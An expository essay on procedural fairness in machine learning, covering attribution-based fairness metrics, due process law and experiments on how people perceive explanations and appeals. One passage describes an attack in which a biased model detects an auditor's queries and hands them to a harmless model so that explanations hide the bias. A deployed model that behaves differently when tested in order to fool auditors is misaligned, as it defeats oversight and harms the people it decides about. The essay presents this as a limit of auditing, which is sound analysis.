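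Even a perfect list of features would leave out how the model uses them. Everyone might approve of a lender considering only income, debts and missed payments, but its model could still rely on missed payments far more for one group than for another. This is one reason some later work, including *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning*, measures how much each feature contributes to a model's decisions.

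## Fairness as a matter of how the model weighs information for each group

A lender has 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B. In each group, half have a high income, half live in the north of the city, and income is unrelated to where applicants live. The table describes both groups.

| Applicants in each group | Number | Would repay |
|---|---|---|
| High income, north | 25 | 20 |
| High income, south | 25 | 15 |
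| Low income, north | 25 | 15 |
| Low income, south | 25 | 5 |

The lender is choosing between two models. The income model approves everyone with a high income. The split model approves people in group A if they have a high income, and people in group B if they have a northern postcode. Either way, the lender approves 50 people in each group, and 35 of them repay. Approval, error and repayment rates are the same for both groups under both models, so both models score the same on the usual group fairness metrics. Yet the split model rejects a high-income southerner from group B and approves an otherwise identical applicant from group A.

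Even people whom both models approve may have a complaint. Amy, from group A, and Beth, from group B, both have high incomes and live in the north. Under the split model, Amy could move south and still get a loan, but Beth couldn't. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* calls this "Regime B", where similar people get the same decision for different reasons. It argues that American credit law already forbids lenders from judging men mainly on credit scores and women mainly on employment history, even if approval rates are equal. Different reasons also create different incentives. In an example from *Explanation Difference*, by Germino, Zhao and colleagues, a model penalises a woman more than a man for debt and rewards her more for education than for income. Women then have a reason to pursue education even if it means giving up a higher income.

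Banning group membership as an input would rule out this split model. But a model can sometimes apply different standards to different groups using only features that everyone accepts, as in the example of renting and car ownership.

### Comparing the reasons for similar people

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning*, define a fair process as one in which the model's internal logic shows no prejudice or preference. Individual procedural fairness requires similar people to go through similar decision processes. Group procedural fairness requires this of similar people from different groups. If Φ(*x*) stands for the process that the model applies to person *x*, the requirement is that

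if distance(*x*, *x*′) ≈ 0, then distance(Φ(*x*), Φ(*x*′)) ≈ 0.

Nobody can read Φ directly from a neural network, so Wang and colleagues use feature attributions, which estimate how much each feature contributed to the output for one person. They mainly use SHAP, a method that takes the difference between a person's output and the average output and divides it among the features. It adds the features in every possible order, records how much each one changes the expected output, and averages each feature's changes.

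The split model approves half of all applicants, so Beth's expected output starts at 0.5. It reaches 1 once her group, income and postcode have all been added, which can happen in six orders. Adding her postcode raises the expected output by 0.5 in three of them and by 0.25 in the other three, so its attribution is the average, 0.375.

| | Income | Postcode | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income model, Amy or Beth | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
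| Split model, Amy | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Split model, Beth | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0 |

Group membership gets an attribution of zero for both women, although it determines which rule the split model applies to them. An auditor therefore has to compare all the attributions. Wang and colleagues do this in four steps:

1. Pick 50 people at random from one group and match each with the most similar person in the other, using the distance between their standardised features. Then do the same in the other direction, which gives 100 pairs.
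2. Calculate the attributions for both people in every pair.
3. Measure the gap between the two groups' attributions with a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy. It is large when people's attributions resemble those of their own group more than those of the other group.
4. Shuffle people between the two sets many times and measure the gap again each time. The final score is the share of shuffles that produce a gap at least as large as the real one.

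This score is a p-value, and a model fails if it scores 0.05 or less. A score near 1 means the two sets are closer than almost any random split would make them, which can happen because each person has a near match in the other set.

A p-value is an awkward measure of fairness because it depends on the number of pairs as well as the size of the gap. Wang and colleagues found that the test detected unfair models more reliably as they added pairs, and chose 100 as a compromise between reliability and computing time. A model that passes may still treat the groups differently in ways that 100 pairs are too few to detect.

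### Testing the metric

Wang and colleagues used one simulated data set and eight real ones, on subjects such as income, credit, law exams and reoffending. For each, they built a "fair" model from features that had little correlation with the protected attribute, and an "unfair" model in which the protected attribute pushed decisions in opposite directions for the two groups. The fair models scored close to 1 on every data set except German Credit, where the score was 0.525. None of the unfair models scored above 0.012.

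This was an easy test because Wang and colleagues identified the unfair models from SHAP attributions, which the metric also uses, and on six data sets they had to alter the data or the training to make the models unfair enough. Their second experiment is more convincing. They gradually raised the weight on the protected attribute in simple logistic regression models, and the score fell on every data set.

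Wang and colleagues also trained a model on the COMPAS records in the ordinary way, with race as a feature. It averaged 0.62 on the test, although the share of people it predicted would reoffend differed by 24 percentage points between Black defendants and others. Such a gap can remain because the test compares defendants with similar records, and the groups' records differ. Wang and colleagues consider this result a counterexample to Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' view, since it suggests that a model can use an unfair feature without having an unfair process. That is plausible if race barely affected the predictions. But someone who thinks courts should not consider race would object to its use even if it made no difference. *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning*, by the same group, explores how the fairness of a model's process can differ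 from the fairness of its outcomes.

### Finding and repairing unfair features

To find the source of a difference, Wang and colleagues repeat the comparison for one feature at a time and flag any feature with a p-value of 0.05 or less. In the simulated data, this method identified the protected attribute and its proxy in all ten runs. In the Adult census data, it always flagged sex and relationship status, which includes the values "husband" and "wife". It flagged race and working hours only in some runs.

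Their simpler repair is to delete the flagged features and retrain the model. The other keeps the existing model and trains it further with a penalty. If *L* is the model's ordinary prediction loss, the new loss is

*L* + *α* × Σ<sub>*k*</sub> average |∂*L*/∂*x*<sub>*k*</sub>|,

where the sum covers the flagged features. The derivative measures how much a small change in feature *k* would alter the loss for a person, so the penalty pushes the model to stop responding to that feature. A larger *α* reduces the feature's influence further but makes the model less accurate. Wang and colleagues set it to 15. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions for some of the data sets.

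| Data set | Original model | Features deleted | Penalty added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 85.1 | 84.9 | 84.0 |
| Dutch census | 83.7 | 82.0 | 80.7 |
| COMPAS (altered training) | 68.1 | 68.0 | 67.9 |
| German Credit (altered data) | 79.7 | 78.0 | 76.7 |
| Simulated | 83.1 | 81.1 | 77.6 |
| Average of all nine | 83.3 | 82.5 | 81.5 |

Both repairs greatly improved the procedural score and also narrowed the gaps in outcomes. On average, deleting features caused 8 more mistakes per 1,000 decisions, and the penalty caused 18 more. The penalty's advantage is that the repaired model weighs information more like the original model, which matters to an organisation that has already tested the original.

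Both repairs remove a feature or reduce its influence on everyone, rather than making the model weigh it equally for both groups. This is a poor solution if the feature is legitimate. In the lending example, the attributions for income are 0.375 or −0.375 in group A but 0.125 or −0.125 in group B, and the reverse is true for postcode, so the test would flag both features. The attributions for group membership are zero for half the people in each group, 0.25 for a quarter and −0.25 for a quarter. Because this distribution is the same in both groups, the test would not flag group membership. The lender would delete income and postcode but keep group membership, which caused the problem.

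### Who counts as similar?

*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* compares many of these metrics and argues that they all approximate one principle: among people who share the same relevant features, the distribution of explanations should not depend on their group. The metrics differ in how they find people who share those features.

Germino and colleagues compare each person's record with a copy in which only the protected attribute has changed, and add up the absolute changes in the attributions. For Beth, the split model's total is |0.125 − 0.375| + |0.375 − 0.125| = 0.5, while the income model's total is zero. They call the average of these totals over everyone Explanation Difference, or EDiff. Any difference must come from the protected attribute, because nothing else has changed. But a model that never receives that attribute automatically gets the best possible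 score, zero, even if it uses postcode as a substitute for race. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* adds that changing someone's race without changing their postcode can create a record that would be rare in a segregated city.

Matching real people avoids impossible combinations, but Wang and colleagues match them on all of the model's features, including proxies. If a lender marked down everyone in a mostly Black neighbourhood, the test would tend to match Black residents with white neighbours who were marked down for the same reason, so it could miss the redlining.

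Good matches can also be hard to find. The German Credit dataset has only 1,000 people, and Wang and colleagues first drew the pairs from a test set of 200. When they searched all 1,000 for matches, the paired people were more alike and the fair model's score rose from 0.525 to 0.708. They recommend searching at least 1,000 people and suggest generating artificial matches when there are too few real ones.

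*Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* matches people who have the same recorded outcome, using only "financial" features. A financial feature must reflect creditworthiness, be legal to use and not be a strong proxy for a protected attribute. Income and length of employment usually qualify, but home address does not. Matched people can therefore have different postcodes, so comparing them can reveal that a model relies on postcode. But the method depends on experts choosing the right features. Matching on length of employment ignores why someone's employment was interrupted, which is the problem Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach raised.

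In *Beyond Demographic Parity*, Mougan, State and colleagues (2023) avoid matching altogether by training a second model to predict people's group from their attributions. If the second model does no better than chance, they say the original model provides "equal treatment". This standard is stricter than demographic parity. A person's attributions add up to the gap between their prediction and the average prediction, so if the attributions carry no information about group, neither does the prediction.

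The reverse doesn't hold, as Mougan and colleagues show with an example that I can put in terms of a college.

Suppose a college adds each applicant's exam mark to their interview mark. One group does better in exams and the other does equally better in interviews, so their totals have the same distribution. The college applies one rule to everybody, but the rule fails a test that checks whether each applicant's group can be guessed from the attributions. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* presents this test as an audit of procedural fairness and treats a successful guess as a sign that the model's decision process differs across groups. But as the college example shows, the guess may succeed because the applicants differ, even when the process is the same.

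### Are attributions good evidence?

An attribution also depends on the baseline, the reference person the method compares an applicant with. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* gives the example of two applicants who earn $60,000 and $62,000, from groups with average incomes of $50,000 and $55,000. If the auditor compares each applicant with their own group's average, their incomes contribute in proportion to 10 and 7, even though the model weighs income the same way for both groups. With $50,000 as the baseline for both, the figures are 10 and 12, which reflects the real difference in income.

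*Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation*, by the same two researchers, deliberately varies the baseline. It compares one person with the typical member of each group who had the same actual outcome, and trains the model to give similar attributions in both comparisons. On four data sets, this reduced the differences by 65–83% with little loss of predictive performance. But the survey's formula implies that even a linear model, which uses the same weights for everyone, passes perfectly only if it ignores every feature whose average differs between the groups. The survey's defence is that such features have no legitimate predictive justification. That seems wrong, since income could differ between two groups of repayers and still help to distinguish repayers from defaulters.

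The same experiments support the claim that outcome metrics miss something. Across 140 trained models, the gap in equalized odds explained only about 6% of the variation in the explanation measure. The COMPAS results deserve less weight because one of the features may have revealed the outcome the models were meant to predict. Their F1 score, a measure of predictive performance with a maximum of 1, was about 0.97, while Wang and colleagues' models were right about only 68% of defendants.

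Different attribution methods can also disagree. When Wang and colleagues compared three, the resulting fairness scores had correlations close to 1. However, they used logistic regression models with standardised features, for which the three methods have nearly the same formula, so the result provides little evidence about neural networks. *GESD* (2026) measures whether small changes to the inputs disturb one group's explanations more than another's. According to the survey, using SHAP alone on data about reoffending showed no significant difference between groups (p = 0.96), but combining it with another method, LIME, revealed a strong one (p = 0.002). *MESD* (2026) extends the idea to intersectional subgroups, such as Black women. Wang and colleagues distinguish this kind of work from their own, because the quality of a group's explanations is separate from the fairness of the decisions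 about that group.

Even metrics with the same purpose can rank models differently. Germino and colleagues compared nine training methods on nine data sets. A network trained only to minimise EDiff came first on EDiff but second to last on Wang and colleagues' score. Networks trained for accuracy, equal approval rates and low EDiff at once did well on both metrics. A regulator that required "procedural fairness" would therefore have to specify the metric, because a company could otherwise choose whichever one its model passed.

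A company could also deceive auditors. The survey describes a 2020 attack in which Slack and colleagues paired a biased model with a detector that recognised an auditor's artificial queries and passed them to a harmless model. SHAP and LIME then produced explanations that hid the bias. The survey concludes that no method with access only to inputs and outputs can certify a fair process. This is a good reason not to let companies run their own audits through a query service, but the attack works only if the model behaves differently under test. An inspector who can examine the deployed model directly is much harder to fool. The survey also recommends models simple enough to read, such as scorecards.

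Dimanov and colleagues showed in 2020 that developers could train a model to give the protected attribute almost no attribution while its outcomes remained unfair. Wang and colleagues accept that low attribution for this attribute alone is poor evidence of fairness, because the model can rely on proxies instead. They argue that reducing the attribute's influence still makes the process fairer, and that developers should reduce the influence of the proxies too. Their penalty extends Dimanov and colleagues' technique, so the same method can reduce unfairness or hide it. Outcome gaps narrowed after Wang and colleagues applied the penalty, which suggests that it did more than hide the problem, but an auditor would need to check those gaps as well as the attributions.

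### When different reasons are justified

Wang and colleagues define an unfair process as one with prejudice or preference, but their metric detects any sufficiently clear difference in how the model weighs information for each group, whatever the reason for it. Recent immigrants, for example, often have short credit histories, so a lender might sensibly give the length of a credit history less weight for them than for lifelong residents. The metric could count that as unfair, although using the same weight for everyone would penalise immigrants for something that is a poor predictor of whether they repay. Castro's law school example has the same structure, since equal grades don't reflect equal ability if one applicant faced more obstacles.

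Germino and colleagues accept that a model may need to treat groups somewhat differently to correct for social bias, but they want the smallest difference that achieves fair results. They object to treating otherwise identical men and women differently. In one trial on law school data, an existing method predicted that men and women would pass the bar exam at almost the same rate, with a gap of 0.03 percentage points. It did so partly by penalising men for their sex, and its EDiff was 0.43. Germino and colleagues' method had a slightly larger gap of 0.27 points but an EDiff of only 0.03.

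Giving the same records the same weight in both groups is an attractive compromise when the records mean the same thing for each group. When they don't, two people with identical records may differ in a way that matters, and equal weighting can be unfair. *From Explaining to Diagnosing* (Fahimi, State and Kasirzadeh, 2025) distinguishes explanations that expose a bias produced by the system from those that expose wider social inequality. A difference in attributions doesn't show which of these an auditor has found. To find out, someone has to investigate why the model weighs the feature differently and whether the lender could defend this to the people it affects. The metrics don't cover that justification, though lawyers would usually consider it part of a fair procedure.

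## Reasons, a say and an appeal for the person decided about

Lawyers judge the fairness of a procedure mostly by how an institution treats the person it is deciding about. A rejected loan applicant should be told why the lender refused, have a chance to give her side, and be able to challenge the decision before someone with the power to change it. American lawyers call these protections due process, and computer scientists call the last of them contestability. A lender that uses only acceptable information and weighs it identically for every group may still give applicants no way to challenge a refusal.

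In *On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions* (2019), Alice Xiang and Inioluwa Deborah Raji argue that machine learning borrowed the term "procedural fairness" from law but applies it to the model, ignoring the procedure around it. That describes much of the work on features and attributions. It measures the share of people who accept the features a model uses, or the gap between two groups' attributions, and neither would change if a lender closed its complaints department. Such work can still help an applicant, who can hardly contest a decision without knowing what went into it, but only if the lender has to give her that information and listen to her reply.

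### What the law requires

A decision based on a secret formula is hard to contest. The Houston school district used a commercial system to score teachers by their students' test results, and relied on low scores to end contracts. The vendor kept the formula secret, so teachers couldn't check their scores. Mistakes were also hard to correct, because recalculating one teacher's score could change everyone else's. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge held that the teachers' inability to check their scores could violate their right to due process, and let the claim go to trial. The district settled later that year and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they couldn't verify.

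A Wisconsin judge saw Eric Loomis's COMPAS risk score before sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis objected that he couldn't examine the formula, which the developer treated as a trade secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence, reasoning that he could check the questionnaire answers and public records behind the score, and that the score hadn't determined the sentence. The court also ruled that judges may not use COMPAS to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and that reports containing a score must warn judges of its limits. Under this ruling, a defendant can correct a wrong conviction date but has no way to argue that the formula puts too much weight on his age.

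Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people have a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects. The right does not apply if a contract requires the decision, the law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still express a view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. An organisation could try to avoid these rules by having an employee sign off whatever the software recommends, so that the decision is not "solely" automated. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made this harder by ruling that a credit agency's score can itself count as the decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

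In 2025 the Court held that the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation, which lawyers had disputed for years. The case began when a mobile phone company refused someone a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The explanation must cover the procedure and principles actually applied, in a form the person can understand, so handing over a complicated formula isn't enough.

The EU's AI Act (2024) adds a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers most systems the Act lists as high-risk, including those for hiring and credit scoring, and applies even if a human made the final decision. It was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, on which the right depends. The Act doesn't settle how an organisation should provide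 the explanation, as Henning and Langenbach (2024) point out in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*.

### Correcting errors or showing respect

*Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026) tests the two main accounts of why people care about these rights against each other. The first is that people value procedures because they correct errors. A written reason may reveal that the lender confused an applicant with somebody else, a hearing lets her supply a missing fact, and an appeal can reverse the result. Thibaut and Walker explained the desire for control this way, and American due process law relies on a similar idea. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court told judges to weigh what the person stands to lose, how far extra safeguards would reduce the risk of a mistake, and the burden those safeguards would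 place on the government.

The second account, developed by the psychologists Allan Lind and Tom Tyler, is that procedures show people their standing in a community. An official who listens to someone treats her as a full member whose view counts. Refusing to listen is demeaning even if the official would have reached the same decision. In a 1990 experiment by Lind, Kanfer and Earley, people who could comment on a work target only after it had been set still judged the process fairer than people who couldn't comment at all did. People who spoke beforehand, when their comments might have changed the target, judged it fairer still, so there seems to be some truth in both accounts.

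Software that makes decisions may become very accurate. If appeals only protect against mistakes, a lender that makes few mistakes has little reason to offer them. But if appeals also show respect for the person decided about, the lender still has a reason to offer them, however accurate its predictions become.

The two accounts also make different predictions about how much applicants value an appeal. Suppose appeals reverse half of all wrongful rejections. They would then help 5 in every 100 qualified applicants at an employer that wrongly rejects 10% of them, and 15 in every 100 at one that wrongly rejects 30%. If appeals matter because they correct errors, applicants should value them much more at the second employer, but if they matter because they show respect, their value needn't change. Most earlier experiments kept the system's accuracy fixed, so their results can't distinguish the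 two accounts, though they do show which parts of a procedure people respond to.

### Dividing food by algorithm

In their framework, Lee and colleagues call for transparency as well as process control and outcome control. Transparency involves stating the rules, using rules that people consider appropriate, considering the views of everyone involved, and explaining the result. They also call for a system that is consistent, competent and well-intentioned, and that lets people comment at every stage.

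The researchers tested part of this framework on 71 people in 23 groups of two to seven. Each group used Spliddit, a website for dividing things fairly, to share out snacks and drinks that its members could keep. Everyone assigned points to the items they wanted, and the website calculated a division. Participants first rated its fairness after seeing only the result. They rated it again after getting a step-by-step explanation of the rules and a table showing everyone's points and items. They rated it a third time after each person had been able to rearrange the table and the group had discussed whether to change the division.

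In interviews, participants said the rules alone hadn't made them see the result as fair. The surveys can't confirm this, because the second survey measured the effect of the rules and the table together.

The table had mixed effects. One woman received so many items that she wondered if the other person had let her have them because she was a woman. The table showed her that the other person had wanted only certain things. But people who had been happy with their share sometimes became less happy when they saw that others had received shares worth far fewer or far more points. Some also discovered that they disagreed with the algorithm's definition of fairness. Spliddit chose the division with the highest product of everyone's points. Suppose three people value their items at 600, 600 and 200 points under one division, and at 400 points each under another. The products are 72 million and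 64 million, so Spliddit would choose the first. Many people would prefer the second, but might not realize that they objected to the first until they saw the numbers.

Being able to change the division had the most consistent effect. Only 22% of the groups changed anything, but Lee and colleagues report that every group considered the division fair after having the chance to change it. Some participants tried to find a better division and realised there wasn't one. Others felt better once they heard why someone wanted a particular item, for example to take on a flight. Similarly, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported in 2018 that people were much more willing to use an imperfect forecasting algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even if the adjustment was too small to make much difference.

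It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from control. Every group went through the same stages in the same order, and the last stage let participants both talk and change the result. A group that could talk but not change anything might have been just as satisfied. The stakes were also low, and participants could see one another's preferences and negotiate, which loan applicants can't do.

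The study also found two less welcome effects of transparency. Once people saw how their own points had led to the result, some stopped blaming the algorithm and blamed themselves. That is reasonable if they had misjudged how much they wanted a chocolate bar, but people could also blame themselves when the fault lies in a badly designed system. Seeing the numbers also made people reluctant to change the algorithm's division. In one group, somebody wanted to give their only item to a person who valued it more. A third member pointed out that this would greatly lower the giver's total, and the group left the division as it was.

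### A rejected loan

Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, separated the elements more carefully. They asked 267 people to read about Kim, a fictional applicant whose bank had refused a loan, and randomly assigned each person one of 24 versions of the story. The versions differed in four ways:

- Explanation: the bank listed only the information it had collected, or also explained how much each item had counted and what would have led to approval.
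- Human oversight: the system was fully automated, or a bank employee reviewed the cases in which the algorithm had low confidence.
- Appeal: Kim had no appeal, could object and send more information to the same system, or could ask a new human reviewer for a fresh decision.
- Stakes: Kim wanted the money for a house or for a holiday.

Explanations made people rate the information Kim received as much fairer but had no clear effect on their overall rating of the procedure. The option to appeal improved that rating, by about the same amount for both kinds of appeal. Ratings of overall fairness were more closely related to ratings of the procedure than to ratings of the information. Human oversight made no difference, and the data were about seven times as likely if oversight had no effect on ratings of the procedure as if it had one.

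Even with an appeal, people gave Kim's voice in the process a negative rating. On a scale from −3 to 3, the average was −1.84 without an appeal, −0.81 if Kim could send more information and −0.65 if Kim could ask for a new reviewer. Ratings of Kim's influence over the outcome were also below zero with or without an appeal. The appeals improved the procedure mainly by giving people the sense that someone could correct a mistake, which fits the first account better than the second. Letting people object to a refusal may be a poor substitute for hearing from them before the decision.

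Participants' written comments show why it would be hard to satisfy everyone. Seventy-five of the 267 wanted more human involvement, even though about half of all participants had read a version that included some. But 47 valued a quick decision, and 39 thought an algorithm would help remove human bias. Some praised the bank for applying the same standard to everyone, while others wanted it to consider personal circumstances. This is the same conflict between consistency and careful individual judgement that Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach faced.

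### Human, machine and mixed decisions

Many experiments have found that people consider automated public decisions less fair than human ones, a difference researchers call the human-automation fairness gap. But in some studies people preferred software, for example for university admissions, or for enforcing traffic laws when they had reason to distrust the police.

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023), in *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, examined what happens between the two extremes. They recruited 1,598 Americans through Mechanical Turk. Each participant read about a police force predicting crime, a school choosing students and an immigration officer placing refugees. Each participant saw all three use the same procedure, which was one of four, and rated its fairness and accuracy from 1 to 7. They were not told the result of any decision.

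| Procedure | Fairness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 4.89 | 4.90 |
| Algorithm advises, human always does a separate analysis | 5.20 | 5.20 |
| Algorithm advises, human only sometimes does a separate analysis | 4.84 | 5.01 |
| Algorithm alone | 4.64 | 4.83 |

People preferred the procedure that combined an algorithm with a thorough human analysis, partly because they expected it to be more accurate. Expected accuracy didn't explain why they considered the algorithm alone less fair than the human alone, since they thought the two were about equally accurate. The differences were modest, and even full automation scored above the middle of the scale.

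The third row is the most worrying, because participants rated a process in which the human usually just follows the algorithm about as fair as one with no algorithm. An agency could therefore keep most of the public approval that comes with human judgement even if its staff rarely questioned the algorithm. Research on how officials use such systems gives some reason to fear this, since human reviewers often defer to the recommendation they are supposed to check. In an experiment by Sele and Chugunova (2024), people who could intervene made the decisions less accurate.

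Henning and Langenbach tested whether giving reasons could close the gap. They showed 4,250 people in Germany, chosen to match the population by age, sex and education, three official refusals. An asylum seeker couldn't move to a centre near his sister, a mother couldn't get a bilingual daycare place for her daughter, and a student didn't get onto a master's course. A human had signed the letters in half of the cases, and in the other half they stated that the decision was fully automated. The letters gave either no reason or one of four kinds of reason. In the daycare case, these were:

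- An empty reason: the authority had followed the applicable regulations.
- A general rule: places depend on the capacity of the centres a parent chooses.
- The rule and the cause: none of the centres the mother had chosen had a place.
- The rule and a counterfactual: she might have received an offer if she had considered centres further away.

The table shows how much each kind of reason raised fairness ratings on a 7-point scale, compared with a letter that gave no reason.

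| Reason | Human decision | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| Empty reason | +0.39 | +0.30 |
| General rule | +0.34 | +0.48 |
| Rule and counterfactual | +0.74 | +1.10 |
| Rule and cause | +0.82 | +1.22 |

When no reasons were given, people rated automated decisions about 0.6 points lower than human ones. Reasons specific to the applicant reduced the gap to about 0.2 points. The gap remained statistically significant in the daycare case, but not in the refugee and university cases. Overall, explaining what caused a decision worked about as well as explaining what would have changed it (a counterfactual). This helps designers because it is often easier to calculate what would have changed a complex model's output than to identify what caused it.

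These reasons were unusually simple. A daycare centre is either full or not, which a parent can easily understand. A credit model may combine hundreds of features, and several different changes might each have led to approval, so the lender has to choose which to mention. It could truthfully tell an applicant that she would have got the loan if she were ten years younger, but this would be unlikely to make her feel better treated.

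### A direct test of the two accounts

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt recruited 1,919 American job seekers through Prolific, a website for finding survey participants. Three quarters of them believed an AI system had evaluated them before. Each person chose eight times which of two hypothetical hiring systems they would rather be evaluated by. In this design, called a conjoint experiment, researchers randomly vary several attributes of the systems at the same time so they can estimate how much each one affects people's choices.

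The systems varied in six attributes. The AI decided alone, screened applicants before a human decided among those who passed, or made suggestions to a human who decided. It wrongly rejected 10%, 20% or 30% of qualified applicants. The other four attributes were whether the employer offered an explanation, a human evaluation from the start (the opt-out), a human review after rejection (the appeal) and an independent audit for bias.

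Having a human make the decision raised a system's chance of being chosen by 27.2 percentage points, averaged over the two ways of involving a human. Cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10% raised it by 28.5 points, and the difference between the two effects was not statistically significant. The table shows each attribute's effect and how much that effect changed as the error rate rose from 10% to 30%.

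| Attribute | Effect (points) | Change as errors rise | 90% confidence interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human decides | 27.2 | −4.6 | −6.7 to −2.5 |
| Appeal | 15.6 | +0.1 | −2.0 to +2.2 |
| Opt-out | 12.9 | +0.5 | −1.6 to +2.6 |
| Explanation | 12.8 | +1.0 | −1.1 to +3.0 |
| Bias audit | 6.8 | +1.2 | −0.9 to +3.2 |

The right-hand columns show the test of the two accounts. A small or noisy study can miss a real effect, so the lack of a significant change wouldn't show that there was none. The researchers therefore used an equivalence test. They decided in advance that a change of up to 5 points in either direction would be negligible, and checked whether the whole confidence interval lay within those limits. The appeal, the opt-out and the audit passed, as did the explanation in a separate analysis. The appeal and the opt-out would have passed even with limits of 3 points.

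The result for the appeal is the most informative, because an appeal is meant to reverse wrongful rejections. A rough calculation shows how far this result is from what the error-correction account predicts. Cutting errors by 20 percentage points was worth 28.5 points, or about 1.4 points for each percentage point. If job seekers expected an appeal to reverse half of all wrongful rejections, and valued this as much as avoiding the errors in the first place, the appeal should have been worth about 7 points at the lowest error rate and 21 at the highest, a rise of 14 points. The top of the confidence interval for the rise is only 2.2 points, which would correspond to an appeal that reversed about 8% of wrongful rejections. Such an appeal should have been worth no more than about 3 points, but job seekers valued the appeal at nearly 16.

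Human involvement failed the equivalence test because its effect fell by an estimated 4.6 points as errors rose, and the interval around this estimate extends beyond the limit of 5. This fall doesn't support the error-correction account, which predicts a rise. It also doesn't clearly show that people care less about human involvement when a system makes more mistakes, because the effect barely changed between error rates of 10% and 20% (28.5 and 28.9 points) and dropped only at 30%, to 23.9 points.

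The drop in the effect of human involvement also depends on whether it is measured in percentage points or odds. The reported averages imply that people chose systems with a 10% error rate about 74% of the time if a human decided and 45% if the AI decided alone. With a 30% error rate, the figures were about 44% and 20%. The gap is smaller in percentage points at the higher error rate, but at both rates human involvement multiplied the odds of a system being chosen by between three and three and a half. In the researchers' odds-based model, the change was no longer significant.

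An exploratory comparison suggests the same. A human can see the applications the AI would reject if it only makes suggestions, but nobody sees them if it screens applicants first. People who wanted a human to catch mistakes should have cared more about this difference as mistakes became more common. They preferred the AI that only makes suggestions by 3 points on average, but this preference didn't grow with the error rate.

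### How much the experiment proves

The respect account fits these results better, but the experiment didn't measure respect. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt mention two other explanations. Job seekers may have assumed that an employer with a very inaccurate system would run a poor appeal as well, which would cancel out the greater need for one. Or they may have taken the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system was better than its stated error rate. Respondents were told only that a human review was available, not who would do it, how long it would take or how often it succeeded.

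A more basic worry is that participants may have rushed their choices. They earned an average of £0.84 at a rate of about £10.22 an hour, so the survey took them around five minutes. Someone comparing two lists of six attributes at that speed may just count the points in favour of each system. The appeal would then be worth the same at every error rate, whatever the person would think after reflection. Participants did notice the error rate, since it strongly affected their choices and 92% correctly answered a question about it afterwards, but they may not have worked out how it affects the value of an appeal. A better test would tell people how many wrongful rejections the appeal reverses and vary that number too.

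The choices were also hypothetical and took no effort. A real appeal takes time and effort, and someone who needs work may not bother with one when there are other jobs to apply for. Participants had to pick one of the two systems even if they disliked both, and people recruited through Prolific don't represent all American job seekers. People may also act differently from what they say about a system. On average, participants were more willing to apply to employers that use AI in hiring than to agree that such employers have the right to decide this way, so a large number of applications doesn't show that applicants accept the process.

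Even with these limits, the results are relevant to regulation. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to commission a bias audit of automated hiring tools and to tell applicants how to request an alternative process, but the city's rules don't require employers to provide one. Participants in the experiment valued the audit least of all the attributes, and less than half as much as the appeal. Audits still matter because they can find discrimination that no single applicant could detect, though most people won't see the benefits and an audit gives a rejected applicant nothing she can use to argue her own case.

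The results are also hard to reconcile with Yurrita and colleagues' finding that human oversight made no difference. The most likely explanation is that the two studies gave the human different roles. Kim's bank used an employee as a quality check on uncertain cases, while the hiring systems put a human in charge of the decision. People may care about who has the authority to decide, and much less about whether someone supervises the machine.

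### Feeling fair and being fair

All of these experiments measure perceived fairness, which an agency could easily raise without improving the procedure. Henning and Langenbach's empty reason, that the authority had followed the applicable regulations, gave applicants no information but still raised fairness ratings. In the university case, when a human had signed the letter, it raised ratings about as much as the specific reasons did.

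People also judge a procedure by whether they liked the result. Esch, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *AI Resource Allocation*, told 929 German-speaking participants that an AI system would allocate work tasks, working hours, garden plots and kindergarten places among them and 40 others. No such system existed, and chance determined who got what they wanted. Participants who got what they wanted rated the procedure as much fairer than those who did not, although it was the same for everyone. Participants saw either no explanation, a short list of the factors considered, or a technical account with a diagram of a neural network, and the researchers found evidence that the amount of explanation had no overall effect.

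This seems to contradict the study of official letters, but the two studies used different kinds of explanation. Esch and colleagues' participants learned in general terms how the system worked before they saw their results, and nobody told them why they had or hadn't got the garden plot. The most successful letters explained why the particular person had been refused. Lee and colleagues' interviews suggest the same distinction, since stating the rules had little effect, while showing people how the rules had produced their own result had a large one, good or bad.

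An agency can learn from these experiments which procedures people will accept, but not whether an explanation is true, whether a reviewer reads the file or whether an appeal reverses the right decisions. Answering those questions would require records of real cases, including how many people appeal, who they are, how many win and whether the new decisions are better than the old ones. If educated applicants appeal more often, a genuine right of appeal could even widen the gap between groups.

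A hearing expresses respect only if somebody is prepared to change the decision because of it, so even someone who accepts the respect account shouldn't conclude that its purpose is just to make people feel respected. A bank could invite rejected applicants to explain their circumstances, thank them warmly and delete every message unread. The applicants might feel respected, but the bank would be treating them with contempt, and they would be right to be angry if they found out. An appeal therefore has to be capable of correcting errors, even if people value it for more than that.

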